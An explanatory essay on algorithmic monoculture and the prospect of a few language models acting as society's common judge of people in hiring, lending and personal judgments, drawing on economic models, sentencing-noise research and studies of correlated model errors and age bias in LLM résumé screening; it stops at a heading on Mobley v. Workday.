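# One AI Model as Society's Common Judge of People

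## How one judge of people differs from many

A common judge of people is an evaluator that most of a society consults, so a person meets the same judgment wherever they go. Large modern societies have mostly done without one. Employers, landlords, banks, teachers and neighbours each judge a person using different evidence and standards, and someone who makes a bad impression on one can try another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change this because all of these evaluators can now consult the same few models.

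Most research on the topic concerns institutions and is known as work on algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It can also cover algorithms that are nearly identical. The opposite is polyculture, in which different decision-makers rely on different algorithms or on their own judgement. The words come from farming, where one pathogen can ruin a region that grows one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept that the analogy is obvious but deny that it settles anything about hiring or lending, and they think critics have overstated the dangers.

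A monoculture can exist without a common judge. If every warehouse in a country screened applicants with one program, warehouse hiring would be a monoculture, but an applicant's bank and neighbours would still judge them separately. A common judge assesses the same person for employers, banks and neighbours alike.

### Three ways a model comes to judge people

An institution can ask a model to screen people. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a Decisions API, which lets a business give a model a fixed list of outcomes and have it pick one. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) gives the example of approving or rejecting a request. The example does not mention job applicants or borrowers, but "shortlist or reject" is a choice of the same form, and it immediately determines whether an applicant gets an interview.

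A private person can also ask a model whether their brother was in the wrong, whether a landlord sounds honest, or whether a politician is a good person. The evidence is often one side's account. The answer isn't binding, but it can change what the asker thinks, and the person being judged will usually never hear of it.

A model also forms a view of its own user without anyone asking it to. A request for help with a chemistry question or a difficult email gives an assistant some basis for inferring whether the writer is careful, honest or ill-intentioned, and the inference can change how much help it gives. The user may get a less complete answer with no stated judgment, and so have little to dispute.

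These routes matter together because one model can serve all of them. Suppose a model tends to read a certain way of writing as evasive. It could make the same mistake about people who write that way when it assesses their applications, when a friend asks it about them, and when they use it themselves. To them, it would look as if three separate parties agreed.

### How many people consult the same models

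Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). The true number is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which counted login credentials and, for visitors without a login, browser cookies. That method counts someone with two accounts twice, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses it. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News.

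Google's assistant, Gemini, passed one billion monthly users in August. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, notes that this is a looser measure than OpenAI's, since it counts anyone who opens the app once in a month. The count excludes AI Mode in Google's search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own.

Each company's share of use depends heavily on what one counts. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) tracks visits to websites, and 林 gives the same firm's later figures along with app data from another firm, Sensor Tower. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives a combined estimate for websites and apps, but covers only six chatbots. Claude, in the last column, is Anthropic's assistant.

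| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web visits, June 2025 (Similarweb) | about 76% | under 9% | about 2% |
| Web visits, May 2026 (Similarweb) | about 53% | 27–28% | close to 9% |
| Web visits, October 2026 (林) | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of assistant apps, end of May 2026 (林) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | over 81% | not given | not given |

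The chance that two randomly chosen visits go to the same company's assistant is the sum of the squared shares. For web visits, this is nearly 60% for June 2025 and about 38% for October 2026. For web and app sessions combined, it is at least 65%. The web figures show a move away from a single dominant assistant, while the combined figures still show something close to a single dominant assistant. The traffic data doesn't separate questions about people from requests for recipes or code, and companies run several models under one name, so the figures show only how large an audience a verdict could reach.

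### A hundred thousand people and ten judges

Suppose that 100,000 sound people each face ten judges, and that each judge condemns a sound person with probability 0.2. About 200,000 of the million verdicts will be wrong. This total is the same whether the ten judges are really one judge consulted ten times or ten judges who err independently, but the mistakes are distributed differently among the people judged.

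| Wrong verdicts against a person | People, one shared judge | People, ten independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80,000 | about 10,700 |
| One to four | 0 | about 86,000 |
| Five to nine | 0 | about 3,300 |
| All ten | 20,000 | almost nobody |

The bottom right cell comes from raising 0.2 to the tenth power, which gives about one in ten million, so the expected number among 100,000 people is 0.01.

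Whether a person is better off with one shared judge or ten independent ones depends on how many approvals they need. Someone who needs a single yes out of ten, as a job seeker or tenant does, is far better off with independent judges. Someone who needs all ten, because any one rejection would rule them out, is far better off with the shared judge. The top row of the table shows that 80,000 people (four in five) never receive a wrong verdict from the shared judge, compared with 10,700 (about one in nine) under ten independent judges. The common worry about AI screening assumes that people need only one yes, which seems right for most of what people seek from strangers, such as a job, a home, a loan or a friend.

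The example depends on three assumptions. One is that the shared judge is exactly as accurate as the others. If it were twice as good, with an error rate of 0.1, wrong verdicts would fall to 100,000, but 10,000 sound people would still fail with all ten. For as few sound people to fail with all ten as under independent judges, the shared judge's error rate would have to drop to about one in ten million. Better accuracy reduces the number of people whom everyone turns away, but more slowly than a variety of judges does.

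The example also assumes that the separate judges are independent, but no real set of judges is fully independent. Correlated errors are mistakes that different judges or models make about the same people. Human employers have made many of them, since a whole society can share a prejudice against a group without any algorithm. Language models from rival companies can also make the same mistakes, because the companies train them on much of the same public text and then turn them into assistants by similar methods. When several models make the same mistakes, they are in effect one judge, and spreading users among them doesn't protect anyone from those mistakes.

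Even a small correlation between judges' errors can greatly increase the number of people whom every judge gets wrong. Suppose all ten judges share a blind spot for one person in ten, and so return the same verdict on that person, but judge everyone else independently. Any two judges' errors then have a correlation of just 0.1, yet the number of sound people with ten wrong verdicts rises from almost none to about 2,000 (a tenth of 100,000 people, times the error rate of 0.2). That is a tenth of the figure for a fully shared judge. An increase this large depends on the judges agreeing completely about that tenth of people. If people instead vary smoothly in how easily judges misread them, following a beta distribution, the same correlation yields about 17 such people. The average correlation between pairs of models, which is what researchers find easiest to measure, therefore doesn't determine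 how many people every model gets wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan also challenge the remaining assumption, that any number of people can pass. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one under either monoculture or polyculture. Even under monoculture, rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next, because the first firm to hire takes its favourite out of the pool and the runner-up moves to the top. In their example, two firms hire one after the other from three candidates. With one shared ranking, six orders are possible, and a given candidate misses out in two of them. With separate rankings, 36 pairs of orders are possible, and the candidate misses out in 12. The chance of missing out is one in three either way, so long as the rankings are random.

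This reply seems correct for jobs in fixed supply, so the 20,000 in the table should not be read as a forecast of unemployment. It works less well for interviews. If ten firms each interview ten of the same 100 applicants, a shared ranking gives the same ten people every interview, while independent rankings give about 65 people at least one. Hedden and Raghavan set out an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that only applicants who reach a human reader have had a chance at the job. They answer that teams that miss the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began, and that an interview without an offer is often worth little beyond some practice and encouragement.

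Many of the things a judge of people gives out are not in fixed supply. When someone gains a neighbour's trust, a bank's belief that they repay debts, or an assistant's willingness to take their request in good faith, they don't take a place from anyone else. In these cases the example applies without the cap on numbers, and a shared error can leave a person with nobody who thinks well of them, when somebody would have under separate judges.

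### The case for a single judge

Relying on separate judges has its own drawback, which is noise. Noise is unwanted variation between judges, or in one judge over time, on the same case, and human judges show a great deal of it. The best-known evidence comes from American courts. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Kevin Clancy, John Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) asked 208 federal judges what sentence they would impose in each of the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously favoured prison in only three of them. In a fraud case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life. In another case, the average was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

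Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein returned to these results in their book *Noise* (2021). The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years over the same defendant. About half of the variance came from some judges being generally harsher than others, and the other half from judges reacting differently to particular cases. For example, a judge who was usually lenient could be severe on one kind of offender.

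Hypothetical cases may exaggerate or understate what happens in court. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used real sentences and found much smaller gaps. In 1986–87, two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in the average sentence they gave. After binding federal guidelines came in, the gap was 11%, or 3.9 months. But averages show only a judge's general harshness. A judge who is too hard on fraudsters and too soft on robbers can have an ordinary average, so the courtroom figures and the 3.8 years do not measure the same thing. Still, the courtroom study suggests that a common standard, even one that humans apply, makes a sentence depend less on which judge gives it.

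A single judge could in principle remove all of this variation. Two defendants with the same record would get the same sentence in any courtroom, and two applicants with the same qualifications would get the same score. (Whether chatbots return the same verdict on the same case is a separate, empirical question.) Consistency also makes errors easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan observe that under monoculture, hiring outcomes follow directly from one algorithm's ranking, so an auditor who suspects discrimination can examine that ranking. Under polyculture, the outcome depends on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. Fixing the one algorithm would also reach everyone at once, which no campaign against prejudice among thousands of managers could do. Finding and fixing errors this way requires an auditor with access to the algorithm and an owner willing to repair it.

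Consistency does not make a verdict right. If one of the 208 judges were picked by lot to sentence every defendant in the country, the disparity between courtrooms would vanish. The expected error in any one sentence would not change, because each defendant would still get the opinion of one randomly chosen judge, but the errors would now all tend in the same direction. The average squared error equals the squared bias (how far judgments miss on average) plus the squared noise. Averaging nine independent judges leaves the bias unchanged but cuts the noise to a third, which in the sentencing data would shrink a typical spread of 3.4 years around the average to about 1.1.

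A common judge that pooled many independent opinions would be better than most of the judges it drew on. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue in favour of monoculture that one could package all the algorithms of a polyculture into a single "ensemble" that performs at least as well, though they say it is unclear whether anyone could do this in practice. Pooling also requires independent opinions, and none would be left if every employer had already moved to the same model.

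The definition of noise is also limited to unwanted variation. Federal judges are supposed to give the same sentence for the same fraud, so variation among them counts as error. It is much less clear that there is one right answer to who would make a good friend, or to whether a cautious colleague is wiser than a bold one. When two people rate the same acquaintance differently because they value different things, a single judge that made their ratings agree would not be correcting a mistake.

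## Two employers and one ranking: when a more accurate shared judge chooses worse

An employer who switches to a more accurate way of ranking candidates will, on average, hire better people, but if every employer switches to it, they can all end up hiring worse people. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in 2021 with a model of two firms. Each firm has good reason to adopt the more accurate ranking, yet between them they end up with worse employees than if neither had adopted it. The harm comes from both firms using the same ranking, and it occurs even when the ranking has no hidden flaw and nothing unexpected happens.

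### The model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm relies on a ranking, which is the true order with some random errors. A firm can have its own recruiters produce a private ranking, or it can use a public one from an algorithm. The public ranking is more accurate, but two firms that use it get the same list, while the errors in their private rankings would be independent.

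The two firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates accept whatever offer they get.

The early firm should use the most accurate list it can find. For the late firm, it also matters whether its rival has just used the same list. Suppose all lists are equally accurate, and the late firm can use either the early firm's list or a fresh one. If both lists rank the same person first, the early firm has already hired that person, and the late firm gets a runner-up either way. The two runners-up are equally good on average. If the fresh list ranks someone else first, the late firm hires that person, whereas with the early firm's list it would hire the runner-up. First choices tend to be better than runners-up, so the late firm does better on average with the fresh list.

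That last step can fail because the two lists disagree about who is best, which is some evidence against both first choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the first choice is still better for several standard kinds of random error, though not for all. Where this holds, a committee with two posts to fill should hire its favourite, then rank the remaining candidates from scratch on another day.

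The firm that hires second also does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because good people are then more often still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both conditions hold, for any level of private accuracy, there is some more accurate public ranking that leaves the firms worse off in total. Each firm does better by using the public ranking, whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people in total if both used their private rankings. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which drivers each have reason to take a new road, but it slows them all down.

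### An example with three candidates

Let candidates A, B and C be worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the probability of a ranking is multiplied by a factor q for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order (the Mallows model). A lower q means a more accurate ranking. Private rankings have q = 0.5 and the public one has q = 0.46.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, private | Probability, public |
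| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Take the case where both firms use private rankings. The early firm hires A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7, for an average value of 2.429. What the late firm gets depends on who has gone:

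- If A has gone, the late firm's list has B above C two times in three, for an average of 1.667.
- If B has gone, its list has A above C 16 times in 21, for an average of 2.524.
- If C has gone, its list has A above B two times in three, for an average of 2.667.

Weighting these by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 gives 2.054, so the two firms together expect 4.483. Neither firm hires A if the early firm takes B and the late firm prefers C (6.8%), or if the early firm takes C and the late firm prefers B (4.8%), which gives a total chance of 11.6%.

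If both firms use the public ranking, they simply hire the top two names on one list, so all that matters is who comes last. C is last 59.8% of the time, and the firms get 5 between them. B is last 27.5% of the time, and they get 4. A is last 12.7% of the time, and they get 3. The average is 4.472. Compared with private rankings, the early firm's hire has improved by 0.043, to 2.472, and the late firm's has worsened by 0.054, to exactly 2. (With these values the second name on a list is worth 2 on average however accurate the list is, so no improvement in a shared ranking would help the late firm.)

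Neither firm has a reason to go back, though. Each has an even chance of being early or late, which gives these expected values for one firm:

| | Rival uses private ranking | Rival uses public ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses private ranking | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses public ranking | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The bottom row is higher in both columns, so both firms choose the public ranking and get 2.236 each, when they would get 2.241 each if neither did. The total is highest, at about 4.51, when one firm uses the public ranking and the other doesn't. The algorithm is useful to the two firms as a second opinion, and they lose that benefit when both rely on it.

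### How much is lost

The loss in the example is 0.011 out of 4.483, or about a quarter of one per cent. With private rankings at q = 0.5, both firms choose the public ranking and are worse off for it only if its q falls within a narrow range, between about 0.450 and 0.468. If the public ranking were less accurate than that, only one firm would choose it. If it were more accurate, the total would be higher than with two private rankings, even if both firms used it.

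The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, the expected value of each firm's hire is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with private judgement. They found a loss of about 4% in a case where values are centred on zero, so that many candidates would cost a firm more than they produce. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking, there is no loss, because after a rival hires from the shared list, the next name on it is as good a choice as a new, independent ranking would give. With some other patterns of error, a firm can even do better by sharing its rival's list. Whether monoculture does this kind of harm therefore depends on how real recruiters and models err, which we can't learn from the theory.

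*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how much firms can lose by choosing their rankings selfishly. (This is Robert Kleinberg. The 2021 model is Jon Kleinberg's.) It proves that the best achievable total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses selfishly, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. The proof requires that candidates' values are never negative, and that each ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

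They conclude that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind. A guarantee of half the possible value isn't very comforting, but the case that comes close to losing the other half is contrived. It has vastly more candidates than firms, only two candidates who are worth anything, and a popular ranking that finds the best one and orders everybody else at random. I wouldn't expect that in ordinary hiring.

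Bias weakens the guarantee. If a ranking can be twice as likely to put a pair in the wrong order as in the right one, the factor of two becomes a factor of five, and with unlimited bias the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The benchmark is also the best use of the rankings still available, so the guarantee doesn't cover what firms lose by disbanding their own recruiting teams.

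### Many employers

Two employers can bring at most two private opinions to the market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that separate judgement can have a much bigger advantage in a large market. In its model, each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, but firms see only that value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error about an applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. There are fewer places than applicants, firms fill every place, and applicants take the offer they like best.

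All firms end up setting the same bar. Under monoculture, an applicant gets a job if their one shared score clears it, and under polyculture, if the highest of their scores from different firms does. Peng and Garg prove that firms under polyculture come to hire only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, while mistakes under monoculture stay just as common. This holds even if the private judgements are much less accurate than the shared one.

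Relying on each applicant's most flattering score works well because that score overrates nearly everyone by about the same amount, so the order barely changes. One of the simulated markets has 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 places, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. A single error has a standard deviation of 0.29, which is enough to scramble the order badly. The highest of 25 errors averages 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Under monoculture in the same market, an applicant's chance of a job equals their true value, and about a quarter of the best 500 don't get one.

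Monoculture does benefit the applicants who are hired, because anyone who clears the bar at one firm clears it at every firm and so gets a job at their favourite.

The result holds only if employers rarely score applicants far too high. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that if such errors are common enough (if the errors have a "long tail"), a large polyculture hires people effectively at random, because an applicant's highest score then depends almost entirely on the largest error in their favor. The result also weakens when some people send more applications than others. Under polyculture, each application is another chance at a score that is too high, so people who apply more can displace better applicants.

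The errors must also be independent, which Hedden and Raghavan think is implausible for both humans and algorithms. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the problem directly for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

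Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, using human ratings as the truth. Among the arrangements with language models, firms did worst when they all used one model drawn at random. They did better when each drew its own, which fits the theory. But they did best when each used one of the latest models from five companies, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. Here the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. We can't tell from this experiment how firms would have done if they had all shared the single best model, and the newest models in it date from 2024.

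### Trying unfamiliar candidates

So far the rankings have been fixed, but in practice employers learn, and they learn only from the people they hire. Suppose the first few graduates of a new training scheme happen to do badly. If every employer uses the same judge, it lowers its rating of the scheme, nobody hires the scheme's graduates again, and there is no new evidence to correct the mistake. With separate judges, an employer whose first graduates did well would have kept hiring from the scheme.

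Hedden and Raghavan regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They study it with a standard problem in which two slot machines pay out at different, unknown rates, and 1,000 people in turn each play the one with the better record so far. Under monoculture everyone sees the same record, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's record. Either arrangement fails if the combined results at the end don't identify the better machine. In their simulations, more groups meant fewer failures, and they prove that monoculture fails more often over a long enough run.

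Hiring differs from slot machines because two firms can't employ the same person. Even firms with identical rankings must therefore move down the list and try people they know less about. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this too, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms with separate judges still hired better people than firms that shared one, and an observer could learn more from their results.

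A shared judge could be designed to experiment by giving extra credit to candidates whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a large American company's hiring data in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that used estimated quality alone. They also note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show users some results of lower estimated quality to learn from them, and that a little randomness, or a few users who ignore the recommendations, can provide enough experimentation.

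An employer might be less reassured about hiring than about search results, because a poor search result wastes a click, while a poor hire costs months of salary. The employer who takes a chance on a candidate pays for it, and all the others learn from the result. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this incentive problem, which is why they model users who always choose what looks best today.

### Combining many judges into one

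Their main reply to both objections is that a monoculture can contain many opinions, and the A, B, C example supports them. Suppose the two employers add up each candidate's positions on their two private lists, break ties at random, and both hire from the combined list. The expected total is 4.483 and A is not hired 11.6% of the time, exactly as when each firm used its own list. So sharing a list did no harm by itself. The public ranking did worse because it replaced two opinions with one that wasn't quite as good as the two combined.

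With more firms, combining estimates can lead to better hires than judging separately. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and gave each firm an estimate whose typical error was half the typical spread in candidates' true values. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly worse people when each used its own, and clearly worse people when all used a single unaveraged estimate. Averaging lets each firm use every firm's information instead of only its own. In the simulations of learning, firms using the combined judge also hired much better people than firms using separate judges, and an observer ended up knowing about as much either way.

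In practice, though, combining the views of hiring managers would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which Hedden and Raghavan concede might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Different firms also collect different evidence. If one gives a personality test and another reads applicants' social media, a central judge would have to do both for every applicant, and the benefit may not justify the extra work.

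Incentives are a further obstacle. Hedden and Raghavan argue that competition limits the harm of monoculture, because a firm that finds new information can hire good people its rivals overlook. That seems right, but this advantage also gives the firm a strong reason to keep the information out of any shared pool.

Combining several language models is much easier, since one program can query them all, but their errors are correlated. If judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, averaging m of them multiplies the variance of the error by r + (1 − r)/m. In Kim and colleagues' résumé data, r was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Averaging 20 such models would cut the typical error by 18%, compared with 78% if their errors were independent, and adding more models would hardly help.

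The true r may be lower, because Kim and colleagues measured each model's error against a human rating, and any mistake in that rating counts as an error all the models share. Still, a panel of chatbots looks like a poor substitute for a panel of people who have seen different evidence.

### When employers want different people

All the results about the quality of hires assume that candidates have one true ranking, an assumption Hedden and Raghavan call an idealisation. Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do more harm when there is no such ranking, because a shared score gives less weight to strengths that matter only to some firms.

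A small example suggests that the harm could be much larger. A hospital and a sales firm are each hiring one of two candidates. The careful candidate is worth 3 to the hospital and 1 to the sales firm, and the persuasive candidate is worth the reverse. If both employers use the same ranking, whichever hires first takes the top-ranked candidate and the other gets the one who is left. The total value is 6 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 4. If each employer used its own judgement and never erred, the total would always be 6. Even if each misjudged its own needs one time in five, the average would be 5.2. Averaging the two employers' rankings doesn't help, because the candidates tie.

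Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025) prove a more general result in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*. They split an item's value into quality, which everyone appreciates, and fit, which varies by chooser. When there are as many items as choosers and each item can go to only one chooser, a public ranking of quality adds nothing to the total value, because every item goes to somebody anyway. Information about fit raises the total in proportion to the weight people put on fit.

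Most hiring is less extreme, since there are usually more applicants than jobs and a ranking of quality affects who gets hired. When any number of people can choose the same item, as with a film, Besbes and colleagues find that a public ranking helps everyone, especially when their tastes are similar. Deciding whom to trust or admire is more like choosing a film, so a shared ranking would help to the extent that people already agree on what makes someone trustworthy or admirable.

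Separate judges can keep their advantage even when colleges disagree about which students are best. Peng and Garg extend their large-market result to groups of colleges that share a standard other colleges don't. If a group is large and its members' errors are independent and rarely extreme, the group still makes offers to the students who are best by its own standard.

The benefit to applicants also remains. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) uses only the scores that colleges give, without assuming that any of them are true, and shows that more students get their first choice when colleges' scores agree more closely. But if colleges come to agree more closely on the scores of students in one group, more of that group end up with no place.

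One model could in principle serve the hospital and the sales firm equally well by ranking candidates separately for each. Hedden and Raghavan mention algorithms that score a candidate's fit with a particular firm, and treat them as a departure from the strict monoculture they defend. Separate rankings only work if employers can describe what they want and the model's rankings change in response. Employers who just ask for the best candidate all leave the choice of standard to the same model.

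## Ten language models screening the same job applicants

An employer that doesn't want the same ranking as its rivals could buy its model from a different company, but that only helps if models from different companies reject different people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure whether they do. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share one would expect if the rejections were unrelated. The division is needed because decision-makers who reject many people will reject many of the same people even if their decisions are unrelated. If two employers each reject half of the same applicants, chance alone would lead both to reject a quarter of them. If 40% are rejected by both, the ratio is 1.6.

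Researchers suspected that systems with parts in common would fail the same people, and tested this on models that predate today's chatbots. Sharing training data had this effect reliably, but sharing an underlying model had it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task.

### How the experiment worked

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten recent language models on hiring. Each came from a different developer, including Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral. The developers have all published versions of their models from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant with set behaviour, so the researchers could see what post-training changed.

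In each test, a model reads a job vacancy and two short profiles, and picks one applicant to interview. The researchers generated the vacancies and profiles by sampling job titles, skills and degrees from a large collection of American job adverts and online career profiles. The tests covered 76 occupations that mostly require a bachelor's degree, with ten pairs of applicants for each occupation.

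One profile in each pair comes in eight versions. The job title, degree and skills stay the same, but the name suggests a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year suggests an age under 35 or over 45. The other profile never changes. Each model judged each version 20 times, and the researchers swapped the order of the two applicants half the time, because models can favour whoever comes first. That makes 121,600 choices for each model before post-training and the same number after it. An applicant's callback rate is the share of the 20 choices that they won.

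Systemic exclusion usually means rejection by every decision-maker a person applies to. Bone and colleagues use a slightly looser test and count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models give them a callback rate below 50%.

### What post-training changed

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Excluded in the least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
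| Excluded in the most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Callback gap against older applicants | 2.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Variation in callbacks that fit with the job explains | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation that race, sex and age explain | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Exclusion tripled, and 17.3% of applicants were rejected by nine or more of the ten models. That share would be about 1% if the models chose independently between two similar applicants, and about 50% if they always agreed. The observed share is a third of the way between these.

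Post-training concentrated the losses on fewer people. It can't have increased the total number of losses, because every choice in the experiment has one winner and one loser. It must also have concentrated the wins, since the two profiles in a pair come from the same pool, and each applicant whom nearly every model rejects has a rival whom nearly every model picks.

Callbacks for older applicants fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to those for younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 shifted slightly the other way. After post-training, all ten models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

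Preferences by race and sex showed no such consistent change. The models tended to slightly favour Black and female applicants. Post-training increased the average preference for Black applicants, but almost all of the increase came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, that had previously been biased against them.

Age therefore accounts for most of the difference in exclusion between groups. On average, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made inequality worse. This is true of the absolute gap between the most and least affected groups, which grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

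The researchers could also track one model, Olmo 3, through post-training, because its developer publishes the intermediate versions. The age gap doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. During fine-tuning, Olmo also began to give much more weight to relevant skills, so if other models are similar, developers can't simply skip the stage that widens the age gap.

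### Separating shared bias from shared recognition of good applicants

Two models might reject the same applicant because both are biased against her, or because both correctly rate her rival as better qualified. Bone and colleagues used the eight versions of each profile to estimate how much the models agree for each reason.

To isolate bias, the researchers take a model's callback rate for each version of the profile and subtract its rate for the version with a young white man's details. The qualifications are the same in both, so the difference is the effect of race, sex and age. They then check how closely these effects correlate between models.

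The study averages each model's callback rate over all eight versions of a profile. This cancels the effect of the applicant's race, sex and age and leaves the model's rating of the rest of the profile against its rival. The study then correlates these averages between models.

Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' biases by 0.09 and the correlation between their averages by 0.38. Bone and colleagues infer that the models came to agree mostly about qualifications, which raised exclusion for everyone, and that the smaller rise in shared bias widened the gaps between groups.

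The calculation shows that most of the new agreement comes from something other than the applicant's race, sex and age. Nobody measured who would do the job better, so we can't tell whether the models agree on that. The researchers did measure how closely a profile's wording matches the vacancy, but this explains only 16.5% of the variation in callbacks, even after post-training. The models could also share preferences that have little to do with the job, such as for certain universities.

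Some bias also remains in the averages, because the rival's name and graduation year are the same in all eight versions. If every model marked down a 55-year-old rival, their shared bias would look like agreement about merit. The effect is probably small, since race, sex and age explain little of the variation.

Exclusion rose partly because some of the models were bad at screening to begin with. Before post-training, Gemma 3, Granite 4 and Moonlight barely responded to applicants' skills. Models that choose almost at random rarely all reject the same person, so their exclusion rate is low, but no employer would want to use them.

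### How far the result generalises

The ten models are mid-sized, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each fits on a single chip. The leading commercial models are far more capable. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that the commercial models might agree even more than these ten do, but we can't infer from this whether they share the age bias.

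The profiles also contain much less information than real résumés. Each lists a job title, a degree, a university, a graduation year and a few skills. A model that reads three pages about someone's career may give less weight to the year they graduated.

Choosing between two people also differs from most screening, in which an employer scores hundreds of applicants and sets a cut-off. In another version, Bone and colleagues had the models rate applicants one at a time from 1 to 10. After post-training, exclusion ranged from 47% to 55% across groups, compared with less than 1% before it, and older applicants again did worse. The age bias therefore appeared in both formats, but the overall level of exclusion was very different. The 17.3% figure is useful for comparing models within the experiment, but it is not an estimate of how many people real employers would shut out.

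The experiment counts an applicant as excluded even if each of the ten models would call her back 45% of the time. If ten employers each asked a different model once, the chance that all ten would reject her is 0.55 to the tenth power, or about one in 400. All ten would consistently reject her only if they removed the randomness, for instance by asking each model many times and taking the majority answer.

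### Errors across hundreds of models

Ten models is a small sample, but Kim and colleagues found similar agreement in a much larger one. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models on another 14,042. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The 60% rate of agreement on wrong answers, mentioned earlier, comes from the group of 71.

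Some pairs of models were more alike than an employer could have guessed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, so an employer would have learned almost nothing by using one to check the other. Neither company has announced any connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none. If the 20 rankings were unrelated, 0.3% would get none.

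Using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left about 60 times as many people without an interview as unrelated rankings would. Some of the 20% who got no interview may have been unsuitable, since all the firms wanted the same skills.

### Mobley v. Workday

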